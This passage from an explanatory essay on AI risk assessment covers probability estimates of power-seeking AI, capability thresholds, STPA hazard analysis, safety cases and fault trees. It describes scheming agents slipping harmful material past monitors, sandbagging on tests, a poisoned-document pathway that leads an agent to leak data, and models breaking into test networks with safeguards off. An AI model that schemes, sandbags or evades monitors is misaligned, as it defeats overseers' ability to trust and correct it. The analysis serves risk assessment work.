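The result was a risk of about 5%. Carlsmith asked readers to treat the figures as tentative. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. Despite the uncertainty, he preferred a number to a phrase like "significant risk", partly because numbers make it easier for people to disagree productively.

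Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed strongly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he estimated 77% and said even this was probably too low.

One of his complaints was about long chains of premises. People who want to sound reasonable avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. If they put roughly a half on every step, the answer depends mainly on how many steps there are:

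$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{6} \approx 1.6\% \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3} = 12.5\%$$

Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise versions of his argument both gave about 5%, and Soares worried that the format had produced most of the answer. The format affected Soares's own estimates, which were 77% with three premises but 69% when he quickly filled in all six.

He thought this happens because people treat the steps as more independent than they are. If the first few steps of a prediction have already come true, whatever caused them probably makes the later ones likely too, so the later probabilities should be close to 1. An analyst makes the same mistake by multiplying the failure rates of two reactor backups that share an electricity supply.

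Carlsmith had mentioned this bias in his report and replied that a short argument can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding how many separate things have to happen. He meant his three-premise version, 65% × 35% × 20%, as a partial check, but acknowledged that it was a weak one because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

He also turned the premises around to estimate the chance that humanity would avoid this catastrophe, and got 95%. Soares objected that this was no test at all, because in the reversed version any one of the premises is enough for survival. A proper test would list things that must all go right. If there were three of them, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of surviving would be only 22.5%. (He made these figures up for illustration.)

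In the same exchange, Carlsmith answered that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill is to split an argument into premises that match distinct events, and to make any common cause a separate premise. This seems right, and good fault trees are built the same way.

But the format cannot explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith assigned 35% and 20% to the second and third premises of the short version, while Soares assigned 95% to both. Even with Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, Soares would have reached 59%. They disagreed about how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people would correct their mistakes in time, and neither had a record of past failures to consult.

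Carlsmith's six premises also leave out most of the pathway. The fifth covers every step from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent loss of human power. Elsewhere in the report he described ways an AI might gain power, from hacking to paying people to work for it, but he meant these as illustrations and gave none a probability. Because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, he regarded the product of their probabilities as a lower bound.

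### Capability thresholds

AI companies needed a method they could apply to a particular model before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Under these frameworks, a company names dangerous abilities, sets a capability threshold for each and tests its models. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards before going further. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the areas that leading companies agree on: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

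The test score measures only the hazard. A simple formula from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, shows what else an assessor needs to know:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

A capability test gives information mainly about the first factor. Suppose tests have shown beyond doubt that the office assistant in the payment fraud example can imitate a supplier, so the first factor is 1. Suppose also that a criminal group has a 10% chance of using it against a particular firm this year, and that the fraud would succeed 20% of the time. The probability of harm is then 2%. If the firm's clerks start phoning suppliers and the success rate falls to 2%, the probability of harm drops to 0.2%, although the test score stays the same.

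The score can also understate the risk. A slightly weaker model that anyone can download might do more harm than a stronger one that only verified firms can use, because more criminals would have access to it. A low score also does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since the testers may have failed to bring it out. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore regard such tests as setting only a lower limit on what a model can do.

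Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test for them before release, without guessing how many criminals will want to use the model. The tests also give a yes-or-no answer, as deterministic analysis does for a nuclear licensing official. However, a "yes" in the nuclear case means that the plant would survive a severe accident, whereas reaching a capability threshold means only that the company needs safeguards, and somebody still has to show that they are good enough.

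Another weak point is how companies choose which abilities to test. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts for identifying hazards but described no systematic method. If nobody at a workshop thinks of an ability, the company has no threshold for it. Wisakanto and colleagues added that the frameworks often consider abilities one at a time and pay too little attention to what a model could do by combining them.

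The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for risk modelling, which it defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a model could cause harm (quoted in Chin). The code also accepts verbal ratings, so a company can follow it without having a numerical estimate of the risk.

### Looking for hazards systematically

In 2025 several researchers tried to develop methods to replace workshops. Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment made the most ambitious attempt, adapting probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and aerospace.

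Assessors start with the system's "aspects", which fall into four groups: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of the world it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, keep everything else the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also consider harms that arise because the system is good at something or bad at something. The combination can be worse than either, as when a system that plans well but does not understand the side effects of its plans competently carries out a dangerous one.

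Next, the assessor traces pathways forward from an aspect to a harm, or backward from a harm to its causes. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent can add outside documents to the files it consults. Somebody plants a misleading document there. The agent later retrieves it while answering an ordinary question and, as a result, sends confidential data to the wrong person.

Assessors then rate each pathway on six levels of severity, from minor harm to global catastrophe, and nine levels of likelihood. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. Assessors can estimate the likelihood step by step, using the three-factor formula or a longer chain of the same kind. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

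These broad bands are a sensible response to the lack of data, but multiplying them compounds the errors. The highest band covers a factor of ten. If each of the three factors were that uncertain, the highest possible product would be 1,000 times the lowest.

The method also does not add up the risks from different pathways. When assessors cannot agree after comparing their reasons, the team keeps the highest estimate, and the summary shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. This guards against underestimating any single pathway. But a system with one pathway at level 6 would get the same overall score as a system with fifty such pathways, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's curve would add the fifty together. A separate table would show the difference between the two systems.

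Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They linked pathways to numbers, but only coarsely. Their spreadsheet tool was an early version, still in its first round of user testing.

Mylius borrowed a different method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed it for accidents in which the parts of a system interact badly even though none breaks. In four stages, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could come about.

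The third stage is the most distinctive. For every action, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Mylius applied this to a company that lets an AI agent work on its confidential code without being sure that it can trust the agent. The company's staff can shut the agent down, and that action could go wrong as follows:

- The agent is stealing code, and the staff do not shut it down.
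- They shut it down when it has done nothing wrong.
- They shut it down too late.
- They keep it shut down long after they have solved the problem.

Testing the agent's abilities would reveal none of these problems, and testing the shutdown switch might not either, since the switch works in all four cases. Mylius also considered people and programs other than the agent. For instance, a human auditor might approve malicious work or receive it only after the agent had already run it.

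Some evidence from outside AI safety suggests that the effort is worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and catching these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

For AI, the evidence is a single demonstration on a scenario that other researchers had already described. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards and followed up only four of the unsafe actions in detail. The demonstration therefore shows that STPA can find ways for a known hazard to cause harm, but it is weaker evidence that STPA would find hazards everybody had missed. It also includes no probabilities. The analyst records which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, which helps set priorities, but not how often the action is likely to occur.

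Chin worked at a higher level and compared six kinds of catastrophe: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The comparison uses seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or accident |
| Competency | Harm from an AI's abilities or from its failures |
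| Entity | Harm caused by people, by AI or by both |
| Polarity | One AI agent or several interacting |
| Linearity | A straight chain of causes or one with feedback |
| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved or also to outsiders |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect |

Chin aims to find safeguards that work for a whole class of risks. Checking customers' identities, for instance, helps against many kinds of deliberate misuse but not against accidents. For risks with feedback, Chin recommends methods such as STPA, because a simple list of steps would not show how, for example, a small disruption can spread through a tightly connected supply chain.

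Some of Chin's classifications are debatable. Chin describes weapons of mass destruction as having an "internalized" reach, meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. But most victims of such a weapon would have had no part in making or using it, so by Chin's own definition they look like outsiders. A company that relied on this label might overlook safeguards for third parties.

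For each catastrophe, Chin also names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of the steps between them. The hazard is usually an ability of the model, because the same ability can serve good and bad purposes. Chin uses the term "risk pathway modeling" to make clear that the flowcharts are not meant to quantify the risk.

### Finding numbers without a record of accidents

Other researchers worked on quantifying risk in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues analyzed over 12,000 incidents in which AI had played a part in cyberattacks to identify the stages that hold attackers up. AI matters most at these bottlenecks, because help with a stage that was already easy changes little. The incidents gave their pathways a basis in real events, but locating the bottlenecks is not enough to estimate how much money attackers will steal.

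In a pilot study, Murray and colleagues tried to convert test scores into probabilities by asking experts to make estimates using AI models' results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. This provides a link that capability thresholds lack, but it relies on the experts' judgement. SaferAI later made such estimates part of a six-step method. Luca Righetti attempted a similar conversion for bioterrorism, using the results of biology tests to estimate how much AI would add to the risk.

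*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposed estimating AI risks using data from technologies that resemble AI. For example, if nobody knows how often an AI-controlled warehouse robot fails, an analyst can begin with data on ordinary warehouse robots, then add a small probability of a much worse failure to allow for surprises. As data on the AI robots accumulates, the analyst adjusts the figures and checks whether the pattern taken from ordinary robots still fits.

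The paper's example is an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Without AI, picking takes 10 units of time on average. With AI it usually takes about 8, but there is a 2% chance of a severe delay. Perrier made similar assumptions for the other stages and simulated the business without AI, with AI at one stage and with AI at all three.

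The stages affect one another, so the model has to link them somehow. Perrier tried two ways. A copula is a mathematical function that makes separate quantities rise and fall together to a chosen degree. A Markov chain moves the business between states, such as normal operation and major failure, with a fixed probability for each move. The results below are in arbitrary units of cost or time, so only comparisons within a row mean anything:

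| | No AI | AI at some stages | AI at all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: average | 12.97 | 10.86 | 11.83 |
| Copula: average of the worst 5% of cases | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain: average | 39.57 | 40.36 | 43.94 |
| Markov chain: average of the worst 5% of cases | 129.83 | 165.64 | 210.77 |

Perrier concluded that AI typically improves the average result but makes rare failures worse. Only the copula version supports the claim about the average. In the Markov chain version, the average gets worse with every step towards full automation.

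The second half follows largely from the assumptions, since Perrier added the rare, severe failures to the AI versions by hand. One of them is not severe, because the AI forecaster's ordinary errors average about 8 percentage points in size, while the separate distribution for its "extreme" errors has an average of only 3.7.

These problems do not count against the idea of borrowing data, because Perrier's example is a toy. Perrier joined a pathway to numbers from beginning to end, and the pathway was simple enough for a reader to check every step. But a delivery company could watch its robots at work and replace the borrowed figures within months. Nobody can do that for the catastrophes that Carlsmith or Barrett and Baum had in mind, and it is harder to say which existing technology those catastrophes resemble.

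## Safety cases for AI from 2024: how much evidence is enough

By early 2024 AI companies had begun to set capability thresholds, and legislators had begun to ask for proof that models were safe, but nobody had specified what the proof should contain. One California bill called for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) thought such wording too vague and proposed borrowing the safety case, a format that six British industries already used.

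Later that year Buhl and colleagues explained what safety cases would add to the companies' own safety frameworks. A safety case concerns one model, unlike a framework, which is a policy for all of a company's models. A company could follow its framework and still release something dangerous because it had set a threshold in the wrong place. In a safety case, it has to justify the thresholds as well. Developers are also free to choose their methods, which is useful because AI changes too quickly for fixed rules to stay current. Buhl and colleagues admitted that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

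The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), a government body that tests advanced models, took up the idea in the same year. Four of its staff and three researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote the template that Goemans and colleagues published in November. They pointed out that companies were already relying on an unwritten argument that a model is safe to release because it did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Writing out the steps of that argument would help outsiders see which ones to dispute.

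Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their sketch of a case for a current model covers only a limited period. The developer allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and software that people build around the model, and for some further training. Once progress reaches that limit, the developer has to write a new case.

### Four kinds of argument

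Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. Here they are for the office assistant that might help with payment fraud:

| Kind | Claim about the assistant | What is hard to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not help fraudsters even with every safeguard removed | That the testers were about as resourceful as real criminals |
| Control | It could help them, but identity checks and monitoring prevent this | That nobody can get around the safeguards |
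| Trustworthiness | It could help them, but it reliably refuses | That it behaves the same way outside the tests |
| Deference | An AI adviser at least as reliable as human experts judges it safe | That the adviser deserves this trust |

Trustworthiness is hard to test. Suppose one message in a million makes the assistant misbehave. A tester who sends 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of seeing this, but a product that handles ten million messages a day will misbehave about ten times daily. Users together also put more effort into breaking the rules than any test team can.

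In 2024 developers relied mostly on inability arguments, which claim that a model is not capable of serious harm. Clymer and colleagues expected them to shift to the arguments further down the table as AI grew more powerful, because that claim would no longer be credible for a very capable model. They also wanted regulators to read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, so that someone would argue the other side. Haddon-Cave had wanted the people who wrote the safety case to do that themselves.

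### The cyber template, step by step

The template of Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument about hacking. It starts from the claim the developer wants to make and works down to something a tester can measure:

1. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer splits attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer undertakes to watch for them, revise the case and take the model offline if necessary.
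3. The developer splits conventional attacks by actor, method and target. In the worked example, a technical person with no hacking expertise looks for software flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The claim is that the model would not raise this person to the next level of skill, that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
4. Test tasks take the place of the real attack. They are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws, and another tests exploiting them.
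5. The developer sets a pass mark, ideally by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search to help them.
6. The developer chooses how to run the tests. The model may work alone, with hints from a tester, or as a helper to human volunteers.
7. The testers run the exercises. They must also show that they brought out the best the model can do and that it was not deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

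If the model stays below the pass mark in every set-up, it can't do the exercises, so it can't give this person an apprentice's skills. If the same holds for the other combinations of actor, method and target, and the plan for novel attacks is sound, the top claim is true.

In step 3, the developer should look for all the relevant combinations but needs to test only the "easiest" ones, which demand the least skill. The reasoning is that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage anything harder. This is less reliable for AI models than for people, who usually learn easy things first. A model could be excellent at finding flaws in code but very bad at a long conversation with a suspicious employee. The developer therefore has to justify the selection, and Goemans and colleagues suggest asking national cybersecurity authorities for help because some attack methods are secret.

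*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and his co-authors, describes a worse problem with the plan for novel attacks. If someone doubts that the monitoring would spot a new kind of attack in time, Assurance 2.0, the method they follow, requires the developer to assess the resulting risk. But the developer chose monitoring because nobody could assess the risk of attacks that don't exist yet. Barrett and his co-authors suggest arguing that society could absorb such an attack and recover, but they don't develop the argument. A developer would also have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a popular model, however good the monitoring was.

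### What substitution loses

At step 4, the developer replaces a claim nobody can safely test, such as "the model would not help this person attack a power grid", with one it can test, such as "the model scored below the pass mark on these exercises". The second claim supports the first only if the exercises resemble real attacks, the pass mark matches real skill, and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

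Each condition can fail. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer eager to release a model has a reason to choose exercises the model does badly on. Volunteers in a laboratory may not try as hard as criminals. A hostile state may have a private collection of software flaws and use it to train the model further than the testers could. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) add that some abilities may appear only when a model interacts with millions of people, and they expect the gap between tests and real use to widen as models take on more complex work.

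If an exercise is easier than a real attack, failing it is good evidence of inability, because the model would presumably fail at the real attack too. Passing it is much weaker evidence that the model could carry out a real attack. When the exercise is harder than a real attack, passing is strong evidence of ability, but failing is only weak evidence of inability. A developer who wants to argue inability honestly should therefore choose easy tests, although commercial pressure encourages hard ones.

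### Where the writer can stop

The writer of a safety case works backward from the top claim until every branch reaches evidence or an openly stated assumption. This rule shows which claims need support but not how much support is enough. The template assumes without evidence that every attack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition. It also assumes that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a model might score below its real ability, which could be false. Goemans and colleagues say that testers should ideally keep searching for better prompts and tools until no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement. They give no such rule for the number of test set-ups, and they call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. Steve Barrett and colleagues observe that frontier AI developers have no equivalent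 of the standards for cars and aircraft software, which specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires.

Statistics can help with the simplest sub-claims. Suppose a model fails an exercise $n$ times in a row and the attempts are independent. The highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

If twelve out of twelve attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper 95% confidence limit). To bring that limit below 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. The difference matters if an attacker can make many attempts.

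### The arithmetic of confidence

Doubts that are small on their own add up. Suppose a safety case rests on ten independent sub-claims, all of which must be true, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. Their confidence in the whole is only about 60%. For 99% confidence in the whole, they need about 99.9% in each part:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{1/10} \approx 0.999$$

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and co-authors, tries this on one small piece of the cyber template. The claim is that the developer can take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack: one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. This piece has seven components, including the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. The paper gives them made-up confidence levels between 60% and 90%, which multiply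 to about 17%. Reaching 95% for this piece alone would take about 99.3% confidence in every component. A full safety case has many more components, and 95% may be far too low when the possible harm is catastrophic.

Multiplying the probabilities is right only if the claims are independent, and here they aren't. Detection, revision and switching off might all depend on the same people and budget. A second method doesn't assume independence. It adds up the probabilities that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 1, which gives the minimum probability that all the claims are true. For ten claims at 95%, the minimum is 50%. The maximum is 95%, which applies if the ten claims are always true or false together. So the 60% from multiplying could be too pessimistic, but nobody can tell by how much without studying what the claims have in common. In the seven-component example, the probabilities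 of being false add up to 150%, so the minimum is zero, which isn't useful.

Both methods also lower the calculated confidence when a writer notices a hidden assumption and adds it to the case, even though this improves the case. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to correct for this, which makes the figure more subjective. They would use such figures mainly for less critical systems.

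It is also unclear where a figure like 99.3% could come from. Steve Barrett and colleagues experimented with using a panel of language models instead of the human experts who usually make such estimates. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the models' reasons. But the estimates may still be wrong, and models with similar training probably share some errors.

The developer could strengthen the argument by claiming less, for example that the yearly chance of damage above a certain sum is below a certain percentage, rather than that there is no risk. The developer could also add a second, independent argument for the same claim. If each argument has a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is.

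Balesni and colleagues planned a safety case with more than one line of argument. It concerned scheming, which means that an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They wrote the risk as a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will})$$

Multiplying the probabilities helps the developer here. Harm requires all three things to happen, so it is enough to show that one of them is very unlikely.

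In the paper's invented example, an AI agent might slip harmful material into the data it produces. An automatic monitor misses 1% of such attacks, human reviewers miss 0.5% of the ones it flags, and half of the undetected attacks fail because the agent makes a mistake. About 0.75% of attacks therefore succeed, a rate the imaginary judge accepts. As a second argument, the developer places the agent in 1,000 staged situations that would tempt a scheming AI, and it behaves well in 99.9% of them.

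The 0.75% depends on further claims, such as that the people playing the attacker were as capable as a real scheming AI. Suppose the assessors are only 60% confident that all of those claims hold. If every attack would succeed when one of them is false, the success rate could be as high as

$$0.6 \times 0.75\% + 0.4 \times 100\% \approx 40\%$$

Doubt about the argument then matters far more than the monitor's error rate. Balesni and colleagues thought that numerical estimates made with current methods would "very likely be miscalibrated", and offered the formula as a way to organise the reasoning.

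Risk models with many steps have the same difficulty, because their errors multiply and hidden common causes also distort their results. But some estimates in a risk model may be too high and others too low, so the errors can partly cancel out, whereas doubts about the claims in a safety case can only lower confidence in its conclusion.

### What 112 papers leave out

The literature on safety cases for AI grew quickly from 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 papers, selected by searching databases and reference lists up to August 2025. Its authors, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that safety cases typically claim safety under stated conditions and rely on tests, and often have one or more of three weaknesses.

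In many safety cases, developers don't properly define what counts as safe enough. They argue that their system is no worse than another without establishing that the other was safe. For instance, the maker of the office assistant could claim that the new version helps fraudsters no more than last year's did, but this would reassure only people who had seen a safety case for last year's version.

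The quality of the evidence is often unclear too. Papers report attacks by test teams without stating whether the testers were independent, how much they covered, how recent the work was or whether anyone could repeat it. In a separate review of 46 papers, Gohar and Hunter found a similar gap in the handling of defeaters, or objections. Authors don't record these consistently, so a later reviewer may be unable to learn who raised an objection, which version of the system it concerned or why the team dismissed it.

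The third weakness is that no more than 10% of the papers connect the claims to monitoring of the system in use and to decisions about how to respond to changes. Feakins and colleagues recommend maintaining any safety case throughout the system's life. AI products need this more than most, because a supplier may replace the underlying model without telling the company that uses it.

Lee and colleagues give a count only for the third weakness. The 112 papers they reviewed are mostly proposals and methods, and several are older papers that aren't about AI. The papers show what researchers have neglected to specify, which may differ from what companies put in their internal documents.

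### Inability after December 2026

In their template, Goemans and colleagues mentioned AI systems that attack on their own as a speculative threat for later research. Within two years, the institute where four of them worked was measuring this threat.

The AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network was small and weakly defended, and the institute said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). A developer could therefore still argue that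 its model could not break into well-defended systems.

OpenAI was more cautious about its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. This follows the logic of a safety case, in which a system counts as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. In September the security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

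On 1 December the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Its designers had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately planted any way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault unrelated to the test stopped its last attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

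By the same formula as before, 12 successes in 12 attempts mean that the true success rate on this range is probably above 78%. Real companies may be harder targets. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may matter a good deal, because GPT-6 Astra had passed only about half of Irregular's tests of evading detection, hardly more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

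These limits leave open how much damage the models could do, but they don't make an inability argument sound. Under the template, an inability argument has to show that the model would not help attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and many real networks are also unmonitored. The argument fails if the model gives a non-expert the skills of an apprentice, and a model that takes over a hardened network by itself has gone well beyond that. The result is what Bloomfield and Rushby call a rebutting defeater for any safety case that says GPT-6.2 Astra cannot carry out serious attacks. Inability arguments remain possible for weaker models and for other kinds of harm. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are weak evidence of inability, because a model that can't break into a hardened network may still be able to break into a poorly secured one.

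OpenAI now has to argue from control and trustworthiness, as Clymer and colleagues predicted. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI adds other layers of protection, including stricter refusals and wider monitoring for accounts it considers risky. The safety case would have to show that a trick which defeats one layer doesn't also defeat the others.

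Network operators outside OpenAI have to plan for the safeguards failing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). A developer that let anyone download a model with these abilities could not rely on the control argument either, and users could train the model to stop refusing.

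## The argument of late 2025: a safety case does not map the ways harm can happen

Developers had often relied on the claim that their models were too weak to do serious harm, which GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins in December 2026 refuted. A year earlier, Touzet and colleagues had raised an objection that applies even when every claim in a safety case is true. They argued that a safety case does not show all the ways a system can cause harm, so anyone who uses it to identify the dangers will miss some.

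### Every pathway or enough evidence

The argument of late 2025 was a response to a perceived confusion between writing a safety case and building scenarios. Most structured work on AI scenarios was by then going into safety cases, and many researchers seemed to think the two were the same job. The confusion is understandable, because the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues sorts attacks by actor, method and target, and the result looks much like a list of scenarios.

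Touzet and colleagues distinguish mapping the ways harm can happen, which looks for every detailed way a risk could appear, from making a safety case, which looks for the minimum evidence that credibly supports a claim of safety. They nevertheless expect a robust safety case for an advanced AI system to be extremely intricate, because it rests on many assumptions that each need research. But even a perfect safety case would not "by default" explore every path to a harm, since its writer can finish without doing so.

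The order of the work differs too. A scenario traces events from cause to effect: criminals steal emails, the office assistant writes a request to change a supplier's bank details, a clerk believes it, and the money leaves. A safety case starts with the claim that the company may release the assistant, then gives the reason, which is that the assistant doesn't write such requests, and the tests that show this. It may not mention the clerk, even though the scenario depends on the clerk believing the request.

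| | Scenario building | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find the ways harm could happen | To justify using the system |
| Starting point | A hazard, or a harm to trace back to its causes | The claim that the system is safe enough |
| Order | Causal: what happens next? | Argumentative: what supports this claim? |
| Stopping rule | Further searching finds no new pathway that matters | Every claim rests on evidence or a stated assumption |
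| Typical error | A missing pathway makes the risk look too small | The claims are true but don't add up to safety |
| Main user | Designers and risk managers choosing safeguards | A board or regulator deciding on release |

The first three rows follow Touzet and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues describe the users of safety cases as the developer who writes the document, someone else who reviews it, and a board or regulator that then makes a "go/no go" decision. The stopping rules and typical errors are inferences from how people do the work.

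Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks by actor, target and type of attack, as Goemans and colleagues do, and get 560 combinations in their example. To estimate the harm, they keep the combinations that have been common in the past or that show the different ways AI helps attackers. Goemans and colleagues keep the easiest ones, because a model that fails at those will probably fail at the rest. Ransomware attacks on hospitals might therefore be essential to the estimate, while the safety case could leave them out if an easier attack already covers them.

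Touzet and colleagues add that substitution replaces part of the real pathway with something easier to test, and they repeat Leveson's warning that a convincing argument can hide failures nobody has examined. They don't reject safety cases, and a risk model can supply evidence for one, such as evidence that the developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards. But they object that a safety case can also rest on test results, mathematical proofs or compliance with a standard, none of which has to correspond to any sequence of events.

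### Payment fraud as a fault tree

In an example with invented numbers, a firm has two ways to change a supplier's bank details. A clerk can do it by hand, or the accounting software can do it after an automated check. The probability that a convincing forged request reaches the firm in a given year is 0.01. If one does, both the clerk and the automated check receive it. The clerk acts on it with probability 0.2, and the check passes it with probability 0.1.

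If these events are independent, the probability that at least one of the two defences fails is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The yearly risk of a loss is then

$$0.01 \times 0.28 = 0.0028$$

or about 1 in 360.

A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the loss. Analysts look for minimal ones, which contain nothing superfluous, and this tree has two:

- the forged request and the clerk who pays, with a probability of 0.002
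- the forged request and the check that passes it, with a probability of 0.001

The two probabilities add up to slightly more than 0.0028 because both defences sometimes fail together. Touzet and colleagues recommend using cut sets to decide which scenarios to quantify and prevent first. Here the clerk's error rate matters more, since halving it would reduce the risk to 0.0019, while halving the software's would reduce it only to 0.0024.

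Conversely, *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines minimal path sets as minimal sets of events "whose nonfailure ensures continued system functioning". In the fraud example, "functioning" means that the money stays where it should. The firm is safe if no forged request arrives, so the arrival of a forged request is a path set by itself. The firm is also safe if the clerk makes no mistake and the check does not fail, so the clerk's mistake and the check's failure together form another.

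An analyst can find path sets mechanically by replacing every "and" in the fault tree with "or" and every "or" with "and", then finding the cut sets of the new tree. The fraud needs "request and (clerk or check)". Swapping the words gives "request or (clerk and check)", whose cut sets are the two path sets above.

A path set must include at least one event from every cut set, because the events in any cut set it misses can still cause the loss. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for reasoning about fault trees, gives an example with two cut sets of two events each and no event in common. To prevent the failure, an engineer has to stop one event from each pair, so there are four minimal path sets, each with two events. The payment fraud is easier to prevent because both of its cut sets include the forged request.

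### The same fraud in a safety case

The company that makes the assistant can't retrain its customers' clerks, but it controls what the assistant writes, so it would naturally choose the path set that contains only the request.

Suppose the company's board will accept a yearly risk of up to 0.001 per customer, and tests show that the assistant's safeguards stop nine out of ten convincing forged requests. The probability that one reaches the firm then falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If a forged request is the only way to commit the fraud, the safety case needs no other evidence about the risk, because the risk would stay within the limit even if clerks paid every forged request that arrived.

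The company has tested one claim about its own product and doesn't need to study the habits of clerks at thousands of firms. A risk modeller also needs the figures for the clerk and the check to estimate the actual losses. With those figures, the remaining risk comes to 0.00028.

### A route through the help desk

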